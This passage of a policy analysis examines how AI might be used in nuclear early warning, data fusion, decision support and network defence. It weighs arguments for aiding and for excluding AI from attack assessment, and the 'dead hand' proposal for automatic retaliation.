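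A real attack would also look unusual. If a satellite that normally sees a handful of launches in a week reports 200 in a minute, either it is broken or a nuclear war has started. To tell the difference, the software would need evidence that doesn't depend on the number of missiles, such as a wrong response to a test signal or a hot spot that stays on the same pixel while the satellite moves. It would also have to monitor the computers behind the sensors, where the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began.

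No programme for this in nuclear warning is publicly known, so it remains a proposal. A related use is predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that engineers can replace it beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists workshop put this among the safest uses of AI in the nuclear forces. Engineers can inspect the part before acting on the software's advice, and they don't have to do so within minutes.

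### Fusing data

Sensor fusion begins by matching detections from different sensors. For example, after an infrared satellite tracks a rising rocket until its engines stop, the software projects the rocket's path to predict where and when a ground radar should see it. If an echo appears there, the software links the two tracks and produces a better estimate of the flight path than either sensor could alone. If no echo appears, the satellite track becomes less credible, unless the radar is broken or the missile has left the predicted path.

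The American system for warning and attack assessment already uses algorithms to combine raw data feeds and characterise potential threats, according to Saltini and colleagues. It is unclear how far machine learning will extend this automation.

The best recent evidence is a September 2026 request for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies. The project covers space and missile threats in general, and Military Times presented it as a tool for missile defence. It is not a nuclear launch system, but an engine that identifies missile threats does much the same job as nuclear warning software, and its results would be useful to the same people.

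The engine would take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports. It would look for links between them and predict how a threat will behave. People would get visual displays, other machines would get a direct data connection, and both would get alerts with confidence scores. Bidders have to show that their software detects, characterises and attributes events better than existing systems do. Characterisation and attribution are a large part of attack assessment.

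The unit requires results to be displayed within five seconds of data arriving, and would prefer two. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams have three minutes between the first detection and their confidence report, so the display could change dozens of times before they had to report. A few seconds of computing make little difference to a process that takes minutes, so the useful saving would be in the time analysts spend sorting and comparing data.

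The request also specifies a normal flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. If that is the total for all sources, it is only about the data rate of a single high-definition video stream, which would suggest that other software processes and shrinks most of the sensor data first. An analyst checking an alert would then have to go back through at least two layers of software to reach the original measurements.

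According to the request, the alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A later user could therefore switch from analyst approval to automatic alerts without buying a new product. Bids were due on 24 September, and the unit does not appear to have announced an award.

Intelligence reports are the most awkward input because they can be counted twice. A report predicting an attack may raise the software's score, and an officer may then find the score more believable because of the same report. The designers could avoid this by displaying a score based on the sensors alone next to the combined one.

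AI could also reach nuclear warning through conventional programmes. The Pentagon is building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a network meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and use AI to fuse the data. Hays writes that the network is meant for conventional operations but that its tools are directly relevant to NC3. Saltini and colleagues point out that most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions. Software installed for a conventional purpose may therefore end up handling nuclear warning data without anyone separately deciding to use it there.

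### Predicting an attack before launch

Infrared satellites give the United States about half an hour's notice of a missile from Russia. Signs of preparation, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, submarines putting to sea and changes in radio traffic, could give much more. Software can compare new satellite images of a base with earlier ones, count the vehicles, combine the results with intercepted signals and other intelligence, and produce a forecast or an alert of unusual activity.

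The military phrase for acting before a missile launch is "left of launch", from a timeline drawn left to right with the launch in the middle. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy about missile defence. The phrase now covers cyberattacks, sabotage and air or missile strikes intended to stop a missile from taking off. Predicting a launch and attacking the launcher are separate activities, but they need much of the same information, because whoever knows that a launcher is about to fire usually also knows where it is.

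The article's main example of such software comes from Rhombus, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client, according to an earlier trade report that The New Republic cites. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what was predicted, because a program can be right on most days by predicting that nothing will happen. There is no public evidence that the software's forecasts go into the nuclear warning system.

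The company's officials also gave Politico an example of prediction calming a crisis. They said that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, the software identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is plausible because a government that can see what the other side is doing has less reason to assume the worst.

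Pre-launch tracking also affects the country being watched. Suppose country B has 40 mobile missile launchers and country A usually knows where four of them are. B can expect 36 to survive a surprise attack, so it can wait before retaliating. If A then buys software that finds 36 of the launchers, and has enough accurate weapons to hit them, B can count on only four surviving. B may respond by moving its launchers out of their bases earlier in a crisis, or by planning to launch on warning. Moving early helps the launchers survive, but A's software registers it as preparation for attack. A then raises its alert level, which B's warning system may detect.

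B's planners need only believe that A might be able to find the launchers. A has a similar problem, since B has good reason to deceive the software with decoys and false radio traffic, and A cannot be sure that nothing is happening when the software shows no activity.

Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, called widespread AI tracking of other states' nuclear forces an "especially destabilizing scenario". He wrote that a state that loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more incentive to strike first. The danger depends on how well the tracking works. Submarines remain very hard to find, which protects the United States and Russia more than a country that relies mainly on land-based launchers.

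Russia and China have already objected to an American project partly for this reason. Golden Dome is the Trump administration's planned missile shield of satellites and interceptors, projected to cost $185 billion. Guetlein, whose panel had picked Northrop's false-track software, now runs the project. He told the Washington Examiner that "left of launch counterattacks" would be a core part of the system. In a joint statement, Moscow and Beijing complained that the project encourages new ways to destroy missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch. Both have an obvious interest in opposing an American shield, but Guetlein says he wants the capability they describe.

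### Supporting decisions

Decision support presents the assessed threat, the state of the forces and the existing war plans in a form a commander can use. Saltini and colleagues list several automated parts in the American system. One tracks which forces are ready without anyone having to ask each unit, another presents options and their consequences at the command centres of Strategic Command and NORAD, and a third composes the launch message after a person has made the decision. They acknowledge that they had to infer some of what they describe because so much of NC3 is classified. Their list is a good guide to the functions but doesn't establish what kind of software performs them.

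Proposals for AI go further. Hays imagines tools that would work like a war game in near real time, estimating how an adversary might react to each American move and pointing out options the staff had missed. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments. They also describe adaptive targeting, in which software would generate and rank strike options as new intelligence arrives. A president's prepared options would then change during a crisis, perhaps between one briefing and the next.

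Strategic Command has been more cautious in public about the timing. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). He said it needed advanced computing platforms that could handle several levels of classified information, and data scientists who understood AI. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Since the command still had these needs and had yet to bridge that gap, it had probably not installed much machine learning by then. Cotton repeated the American pledge to keep a human in the loop.

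Saltini and colleagues say this was the first of the command's annual statements to include a section on NC3 and AI, and they read it as making AI "central" to modernisation. The section covers less than a page and deals mostly with cybersecurity. At an intelligence conference in Florida in August 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads the command, listed AI with autonomy, information warfare and precision weapons among the things reshaping the threat, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. His remarks explain why the command wants to keep up with AI, but not where in the warning chain it would use the technology.

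Other evidence suggests interest in AI, but not that systems are in use. The New Republic found advertisements for an AI engineer to simplify command and control at Strategic Command, a Lockheed Martin AI researcher at Strategic Command's Nebraska headquarters, and a specialist to help simulate nuclear deterrence missions. The magazine concluded that AI is "increasingly being integrated" into nuclear command. The advertisements show that contractors expect work, but not what it will produce or whether the military will accept it.

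Saltini and colleagues also infer too much from the AI companies' agreements with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI has given researchers there access to its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the government to evaluate its Claude model's performance and risks in the nuclear domain. From these and other developments, they judge it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is already under way. The laboratories design and maintain warheads but don't run the warning system, and the agreements' stated purposes, such as research and reducing nuclear risk, don't involve assessing attacks.

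The workshop participants considered AI riskier in planning, targeting and decision support than in early warning, which they counted among the low-stakes uses. Their reasoning applies to the rule-based software that has combined data streams for decades. It is less convincing for a learned model, because an error in early warning would make a president ask for options in the first place.

### Protecting networks

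An attacker who can't destroy the warning system might try to break into it. Defensive software monitors the traffic between computers and the logs of each machine's activity. A machine-learning model learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, such as a radar terminal suddenly connecting to an unfamiliar computer. The software then alerts a person or acts by itself, for example by cutting the connection.

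At Congress's direction, Strategic Command is leading the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which is meant to give the NC3 network a common way to detect intrusions, whatever hardware each site uses. Cotton wrote that the wider effort would include "tailored incorporation" of AI and machine learning. Hays adds that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing autonomous cyber defence agents for critical military networks.

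Neuman wanted AI for a related use, choosing routes for messages when jamming or damage blocks a link. Saltini and colleagues argue that people cannot reroute messages at machine speed, which is also an argument for letting the software act without human approval.

Most cyber defence work has little to do with judging an attack, but it can affect that judgement when the software acts on a system that carries warning data. For example, the software could mistake a burst of radar messages for an intrusion and cut the link. The warning teams would then lose the radar data just as the radar was detecting something, and would have only the satellites to rely on. Someone has to decide in advance which connections the software may cut by itself, and a radar link probably should not be one of them.

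### A lower priority than other military AI

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They note that work on NC3 cybersecurity has continued.

Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The workshop participants found that much of the system is too old to run modern AI, and those with government experience said that people who work on NC3 are unwilling to take risks with the system. But the participants knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding which AI proposals to accept. Old equipment and cautious staff are slowing adoption, but the current modernisation will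 remove the first obstacle.

Even if nuclear programmes are a low priority for AI, it can also affect nuclear warning through intelligence analysis, which is among the Pentagon's biggest uses of AI. Intelligence shapes how warning teams see the international situation. If an AI summary convinces them that a rival is preparing for war, they will judge an ambiguous plume to be more dangerous, even if no AI processed the sensor data. Shanahan warned in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI across nuclear command "and beyond" may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

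### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less is public about other countries, and many claims about them are inferences from their equipment or their geography.

China made the clearest recent official statement in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement concerns the decision to use the weapons, so it would allow AI in detection, fusion or assessment. Saltini and colleagues infer from China's simpler NC3 system that it could adopt new technology quickly, but this isn't evidence that it has done so. The status of machine learning in Chinese warning systems is unknown.

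According to the Federation of American Scientists, four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements in favour of human control over nuclear decisions. The fifth is presumably Russia, although Russian officials may have addressed the subject in other ways. Russia's Perimeter system shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of retaliation, but it dates from the Soviet period and is not evidence of machine learning in Russian warning centres today. Like the United States, Russia has ageing Cold War equipment to replace, so it will have similar opportunities to add AI, but it is not known whether it has taken them.

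Britain and France are presumably among the four, and AI in their own warning and command is also best marked unknown. One of the American programme's warning radars is in Britain, so new American fusion software could process data from a British site even if Britain changed nothing in its own nuclear command.

There is more public information about who makes nuclear decisions in India and Pakistan than about the software they use. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a political council under the prime minister and a supporting executive council. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under its prime minister, and a military body called the Strategic Plans Division manages nuclear matters. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries concentrate their command centres close to the political leadership and have less infrastructure, which raises the danger of a single point of failure.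 One new program could therefore affect a larger share of either system than it would in the United States. Very short missile flight times give both countries a reason to want faster assessment. None of this shows that either has put AI into nuclear warning, so their status is also unknown.

This lack of information could itself affect a crisis. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that states might assume a rival had connected its early warning system to an automated launch. A government that believed this would treat any false alarm in the rival's system as a possible cause of war, and might put its own forces on higher alert even if the rival had automated nothing.

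## The case for AI as an aid and the case for keeping it out of attack assessment

Most people who write about AI and nuclear weapons agree that a person should decide whether to launch. A guest on a Lawfare podcast had talked to several former heads of US Strategic Command, all of whom were adamant about keeping a human in the loop. The guest thought this missed the real issue, because AI is already spreading into threat identification and decision support.

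Both sides want a person to make the launch decision, so a promise to that effect doesn't settle whether machine learning should help judge if an attack is under way. Supporters think it would make warnings more accurate and give leaders more time to think, if engineers build it well. Opponents would keep it out of attack assessment, or out of early warning altogether, and use it only for jobs such as maintenance and cybersecurity.

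### Better filtering and more time

The case for AI as an aid starts with the amount of data. The notice for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' online event *Decision Time* (2026) calls AI "a natural consideration" where vast amounts of data shape high-stakes outcomes. Such claims rarely come with numbers. The best public figure for missile warning is Reim's ratio of about 1,200 false alarms to each real launch. If an analyst spent 30 seconds on each false alarm, the work would take ten hours per launch. A warning centre could manage this over a day or two, but it would need 200 analysts if all the alarms came within three minutes.

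This shows that analysts need software, which they have had since the first warning radars. It supports machine learning only if a learned model sorts the tracks better than written rules do. Hays thinks it might, and says AI could help distinguish space debris and solar reflections from real threats. He also argues that clearer and more certain warning data would allow longer conferences with more decision-makers. That would help senior advisers join the call in time, which Blair says they sometimes fail to do. Hays adds that these benefits depend on people designing and operating the AI correctly.

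On Blair's timeline, if software cut the warning teams' assessment from three minutes to one and every later step took as long as before, the president would have about nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But the ground radars would not detect the missiles any sooner, so the extra two minutes would come at the start of the deliberation, when the evidence is weakest.

Filtering out false alarms might be more valuable than speed. If analysts dismiss a reflection off a cloud before anyone starts a conference call, no leader has to make a hurried decision about it.

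Another argument for AI is based on deterrence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024), of the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, write that AI could reduce nuclear risk, "if properly implemented", by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. A government that trusts its warning system and expects its forces to survive has less reason to fear a surprise attack. They want machines to supply precision and speed while people supply flexible judgement. When they returned to the subject in June 2026, they still thought the American commitment to human control needed much work.

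### Outputs that people can check

Supporters also argue that AI carries less risk when people have time to check its output. This argument comes from the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop, where presenters thought that output people can validate and use without time pressure "notionally posed lower concerns" than output that supports a rapid decision and cannot be validated. That is a weaker claim than saying the first kind is safe.

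Time pressure and checkability are separate conditions, so there are four possible combinations. The examples here are hypothetical.

| | People can check the output | People cannot check the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No time pressure** | A forecast that a radar part will soon fail, which an engineer can confirm by inspecting the part | A prediction, made months ahead, of how a rival leader would respond to a strike |
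| **Only minutes available** | A flag on a hot spot that stays on one pixel while the satellite moves, which an analyst can see in the image | A single "high confidence" score that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data |

The presenters compared only the top-left and bottom-right cases. Most missile warning belongs in the bottom row, so its safety depends on whether an analyst can check the output in a minute or two. An analyst might be able to do that if the output points to a visible feature in an image, but probably not if it is a combined score.

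Participants in the workshop concluded that AI is most beneficial where the stakes are low, the measures of success are clear, real data are available and people can oversee it. A program that removes false tracks meets most of these conditions on an ordinary day, because the satellites produce many false tracks and analysts can later find out what caused them. During an apparent attack, the same program would face the highest possible stakes with no real examples and very little oversight. Its risk therefore depends on the circumstances in which it is used as well as on its function.

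Some of the enthusiasm for AI concerns predicting people's behaviour rather than detecting missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* urges the Pentagon to use AI, including large language models, to understand escalation pathways. The workshop participants counted predicting an adversary's behaviour among the risky uses. In peacetime, officials would have time to question such a prediction but few ways to check whether it was right.

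### The conditions supporters attach

Hays makes six recommendations for modernising American nuclear command, control and communications.

| Recommendation | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| Put resilience and redundancy before raw speed | The system keeps working when parts of it fail, and fast software does not bypass the sensors that should confirm a first alarm |
| Build explainable AI that outsiders can audit | Commanders can see why the software reached its result, and independent teams try to make it fail |
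| Go beyond a superficial human in the loop | Screens and procedures encourage reflection, for example by showing trade-offs rather than a choice between two options |
| Harden the system against hostile AI and cyberattack | Engineers guard against poisoned training data and deception, and keep monitoring the software after installation |
| Prepare for AI on several sides | Planners consider how rival systems might react to each other and speed up a crisis |
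| Use AI for adaptive planning and post-attack assessment | Software helps to revise plans and find surviving forces and communications, while people make the decisions |

He cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, to show the danger of putting speed first. He compares the shootdown to an automated process that leaves people too little time to deliberate.

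Hays also sorts uses of AI by risk. He rates predictive maintenance, training simulators and monitoring the health of warning sensors as low risk. He rates software that automatically ranks information in command centres as medium risk, because it changes how leaders see the situation. His high-risk group includes AI that launches weapons without human authorisation and automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models that shorten the time for a human decision.

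Hays's position is stricter than the word "aid" suggests. He considers systems that lack transparency or external scrutiny unacceptable in nuclear operations, and he acknowledges that AI becomes harder to explain as it becomes more capable. He would therefore reject a learned model that fused satellite and radar data but couldn't show the reasons for its output. An opponent of AI in warning would reject it too, so the two would disagree only about a future model that could explain itself.

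Depp and Scharre set out their conditions as questions for the Pentagon. American policy requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing" a president's nuclear decisions. They ask whether an officer could satisfy this by passing on an algorithm's recommendation, or would have to understand the data and form a separate judgement, and how much raw data the officer should review. They think a human in the loop isn't enough by itself, and cite two friendly aircraft that American Patriot air-defence units shot down in 2003 even though humans were in the loop.

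They also ask whether the military should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, just as dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor. This would help if one model had learned a bad rule, but it would help less if both received the same corrupted satellite feed, because they could then make the same mistake. The military would therefore still need two kinds of sensor.

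### The case for exclusion

Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the clearest argument for keeping AI out of attack assessment in her Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*. She lists early warning and command and control among the areas that "should be off-limits for AI". She would limit AI and automation in the nuclear system to cybersecurity, business processes and analytics, and simple tasks such as making sure backup power switches on.

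Her ban is not absolute. She accepts that efforts to confirm a warning from satellite or radar data can be partially automated, which the existing system already requires. She wants people to stay in control of early warning until engineers can prevent faults such as hallucination, in which a model produces false content, and spoofing, in which someone deceives it with false signals.

Hallucination is mainly a problem for language models. A program that classifies rocket plumes wouldn't write false intelligence, but it could still give a cloud a high score for "missile". Dumbacher's warning about inaccurate confidence assessments covers this kind of error.

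Her argument about data applies to any learned model. Nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so engineers would have to train a detection system on missile tests, space tracking data and synthetic examples. Suppose an archive contains 5,000 real launches, nearly all of them single missiles or space rockets. A model could learn from it what an exhaust plume looks like, but the archive has no example of 300 missiles leaving their silos together, so nobody could measure how often the model would assess such an attack correctly. Engineers could simulate these attacks, but the model would then learn what its designers expect an attack to look like.

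A nuclear crisis would also leave little time to question the model. A commander who doubts a human analyst can ask what the analyst saw and what else it might be, but a learned model may provide only a score. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists workshop that there would probably be too little time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently, and that people would be unlikely to oppose a system that reported a launch. His institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and paid for the workshop, so he isn't a neutral observer, but Blair's timeline shows the same time limit.

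The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. According to Depp and Scharre, he was suspicious because the system showed very few missiles and the radars had not detected them. Both reasons depended on seeing the separate pieces of evidence. If fusion software had combined everything into one high score, Petrov might not have known that the radar data did not match the satellite warning.

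### What the extra minutes are worth

Opponents also doubt that faster warning is of much use to a country that can wait to respond. Dumbacher argues that the United States should put accuracy before speed because it has capable second-strike forces. She suggests requiring time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a nuclear decision. In the hypothetical case above, AI gave the president two extra minutes, but deciding to ride out the attack could give hours.

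Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that governments can gain time to decide in several ways, and that nobody had tested AI against the alternatives. The workshop report recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine or organisation, and with simpler technology, before installing it. Better communications with submarines, for example, might make it easier to wait.

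This weakens the argument about speed but not the one about false alarms, since a president who plans to wait would still benefit from accurate warnings. The point also applies mostly to countries whose forces can survive an attack. A country facing a missile flight time of a few minutes has more use for fast software, but its officers would have even less time to check the result.

### How the software presents the evidence

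A president could be free to make the final decision and still depend on a program's description of the facts. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation of American Scientists' work on global risk, compares a green box that reports "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red box that reports "missile launch preparation detected". Both could be based on the same sensor data, but the red box makes an attack seem much closer.

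Depp and Scharre used almost the same example a year earlier. They prefer "fueling" to "preparing to launch" because "fueling" describes what the software detected, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong. They treat this as a problem that better design can solve. Wolfsthal is less confident, because officials have always taken extreme care over the information they give to leaders, and delegating that job to AI would add unpredictable risks.

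A Nuclear Threat Initiative study based on interviews with 32 experts (NTI, 2025) described a similar concern, that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if AI undermines the information people rely on. This concern supports protecting the evidence as well as the launch decision. It doesn't by itself support excluding AI from attack assessment, because a government could protect the evidence by giving officers the raw data or requiring a second source.

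Human advisers also choose which facts to emphasise, and they have their own biases. Some workshop participants thought AI could reduce these biases and present a more balanced analysis. But an adviser can explain a choice of words and take responsibility for it, and Congress has confirmed many of the senior officials who brief a president. If a program's wording misled the president, it would be harder to say who was responsible.

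Leaders could still see AI-generated material even if AI were kept out of the sensors. Dumbacher is mainly concerned about deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio. She notes that officials checking a warning might look at social media and foreign news for context, and that presidents see such material on their own phones. A fake video of a foreign leader announcing an attack could therefore make a false alarm more convincing, even if no AI had processed the satellite data. Her remedies, which are separate from the ban, include allowing only verified and unaltered data into critical conference calls and labelling AI-generated intelligence, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already does.

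### Who wants exclusion and who wants caution

General unease about AI in nuclear systems is much more common than calls to keep it out of early warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used the Perplexity chatbot to search for works published since 2022 and found several hundred, in which the prevailing view appeared to be negative. A chatbot search is a rough way to measure opinion, and Lin left out articles expressing the views of the US military, where support for AI may be stronger.

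Many cautious organisations expect AI to play some part in warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants governments to implement it responsibly and use it to create time for accurate decisions rather than to rush them. The 2025 workshop report recommends making the most sensitive parts of nuclear command off-limits, but gives launch authority, not missile warning, as its example. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a later roundtable, where experts thought policies could reduce the risks and identified areas where AI might be useful.

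The military could compromise between using AI throughout the warning process and banning it. Engineers have many recordings of rocket plumes but none of a nuclear missile attack, so a learned model could help decide whether a hot spot is a rocket, while people judge whether several rockets amount to an attack. Dumbacher's proposal is stricter because it covers early warning as a whole. The compromise would keep most of the benefit of filtering, but a mistake about the hot spots could still mislead the people judging whether there is an attack.

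### How each side answers the other

Supporters of AI can point out that older systems have also failed. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet one of 1983 all happened without modern machine learning. A government that excludes AI still has the errors of its current software and staff, so the relevant comparison is between two imperfect systems.

This is a good objection to the idea that keeping AI out is safe in itself, but it doesn't show that AI would have prevented those alarms. The two American alarms began in the computers behind the sensors. AI that monitored those computers for faults might have helped, but a better classifier of missile plumes would not have. Dumbacher might accept such monitoring, since she allows simple support tasks.

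Supporters can also reply that people have no experience of nuclear attack either. Officers train on exercises, much as models are trained on simulations. The opponents' best answer is that people can use knowledge from outside the exercise. Petrov found the small number of missiles suspicious because of a belief about how the United States would start a war, which a model could not learn from plume recordings. Depp and Scharre agree that AI often lacks the contextual understanding Petrov used. General-purpose models contain far more knowledge about the world than a plume classifier does, but they are harder to explain and test.

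Opponents also worry that people may stop checking an aid that works well. Suppose a model produces ten outputs a day that need judgement and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It would make a mistake about every 100 days, and an officer who works one shift in five would see one about every 500 days. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 10,000, the same officer would see a mistake about every 14 years, which is longer than most postings, and would have almost no practice in overruling the machine.

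The better model could still be safer, depending on how much attention the officer loses. Suppose that the original model is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and officers miss 5 per cent of its mistakes. One output in 20,000 is then both wrong and uncaught. If the improved model makes a tenth as many mistakes but officers miss half of them, the rate is the same. If they miss fewer than half, the new system is safer.

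The Federation of American Scientists workshop participants also worried that people would lose skills as they relied on automation, and might panic if it failed. Aguirre noted the opposite danger, that sceptical staff could ignore a useful warning. Hays suggests letting qualified users flag, annotate and correct AI outputs, with a record of every change. This would give officers a reason to keep examining the results, although they would have to do most of this work between crises. The military could also insert known errors to keep officers alert, but it would have to keep those errors out of live warnings, since the false alarm of 1979 came from a test scenario.

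Competition between states might weaken either policy. Workshop participants discussed whether China's actions should change how the United States assesses AI in its own nuclear system. A better Chinese warning program wouldn't make an American one more reliable, so it is a poor reason to lower standards. But governments may not reason this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks states will take in adopting AI. A government that believed it was falling behind might install software before testing it properly.

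### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that tests could help establish, most basically how often a learned model would be wrong during an attack or a serious crisis rather than on an ordinary day. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance is not enough in nuclear command, and that decision-makers need assurances about the worst case. It reports that engineers are becoming able to prove that some kinds of AI will never fail under standard operating conditions. Such a proof would answer part of Dumbacher's objection, but someone would still have to show that a nuclear attack falls within those conditions.

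It also matters whether officers catch more errors with the software than without it. A fair test would give both groups the same sensor data and the same few minutes to assess it, and would include cases in which the software gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

The value of faster processing depends on whether leaders get the time it saves. Supporters expect leaders to use that time for consultation. Some workshop participants feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time than before. Exercises could test this by recording when the president's deliberation starts and ends, with and without the software.

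Governments would then need to know whether a simpler change could achieve the same result. If better communications or a firm plan to wait gave the president more time than AI did, there would be little reason to accept AI's added risk. The answer depends on whether leaders, forces and radio links would survive the first strike. This varies between countries, and governments keep it largely secret.

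## The case for on-the-loop control and automatic retaliation

Some steps in missile warning and defence happen too fast for a person to approve them. Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying cruise missile 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 100 seconds. If eight arrive together, an officer who must approve each shot has about 12 seconds per missile, and the interceptors need some of that time to reach their targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons therefore lets such defences fire under the supervision of a person on the loop.

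Warning centres have a similar problem. If 300 warheads were in flight and software revised each track every ten seconds, it would make 1,800 revisions a minute. Nobody could approve each one, but a supervisor could monitor the tracks as a whole and stop the software if it went wrong.

Sorting intelligence is slower work, but there is too much material for people to approve every step. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, describes the Aleksandrovsk, a Soviet cargo ship. American intelligence had photographs of the ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis of 1962. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that warheads were probably there. Software that matched ships across photographs might have alerted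 an analyst in time. O'Brien opposes automatic retaliation, but he wants this kind of automation.

These examples suggest a rough test for running a step without prior approval. The step should be too fast or too frequent for approval, and a mistake should be easy to correct. Telling a radar to search the patch of sky where a satellite track is heading clearly passes, because a wrong instruction wastes only a few seconds of radar time. Firing an interceptor is a harder case, since it might hit a friendly aircraft. Launching a nuclear missile fails the test because nobody can recall it, so the case for automatic retaliation needs other premises.

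### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known version of this argument is Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). Adam Lowther was then research director at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They wrote that the United States "may need to develop" an automated response system based on AI that would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response from those the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out.

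Lowther and McGiffin's main premise is that leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack, a trend they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin argue that hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and stealthy cruise missiles could cut it further. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Some opponents accept this premise. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a Reader Supported News essay that opposes their proposal, grants that they are "right about the decision window".

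The second premise is the threat of decapitation. An enemy could use hard-to-detect missiles to destroy command posts and communications before the main attack. The United States might then have plenty of weapons left but nobody able to order their use.

Their third premise is that deterrence depends on the enemy being sure that retaliation will follow an attack. An automatic system removes the enemy's hope that a president will hesitate, panic or die before ordering it. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined such a device as a "little black box". As an article in War on the Rocks explains, the more automatic the response, the less reason an enemy has to test a leader's nerve. But the enemy must know about the box and believe that it works.

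Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, strike first when intelligence shows an attack coming, or place its own fast weapons near its rivals to push them into arms control. They find drawbacks in all three, but concede that AI is "no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. They say they mainly want the government to confront the loss of time, whichever option it chooses.

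*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a follow-up published in War on the Rocks five years later, is more definite. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the warning and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, the software would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response without the president. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

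Manual mode keeps the president in the loop for launch. Automatic mode as described has no countdown or cancel button, so people would be out of the loop once the president had switched it on. The software would then have to judge which of the president's preset responses fits an attack, although Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. Suppose the president has chosen one response to a strike on Washington and a much larger one to an attack on the missile silos, and the warning system detects 40 missiles, some of them on paths that could end at either. The software's choice between the two responses could change the number of warheads launched by hundreds.

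They add the safeguard that a human must step in unless several algorithms of different design agree. Suppose three algorithms each recognise a real attack 98 times in 100 and their errors are independent. All three will agree about 94 times in 100, and the other six cases will need a person. This precaution is sensible when staff are available, but it could fail after a decapitating strike because the people who are supposed to step in may be dead.

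In their follow-up, Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the regular exercises for nuclear command, so a president would face the decision without having practised it. Rehearsing the choices in peacetime is the most attractive part of the follow-up, and it would help even if the dead hand were never built.

### How the Soviet Perimeter system works

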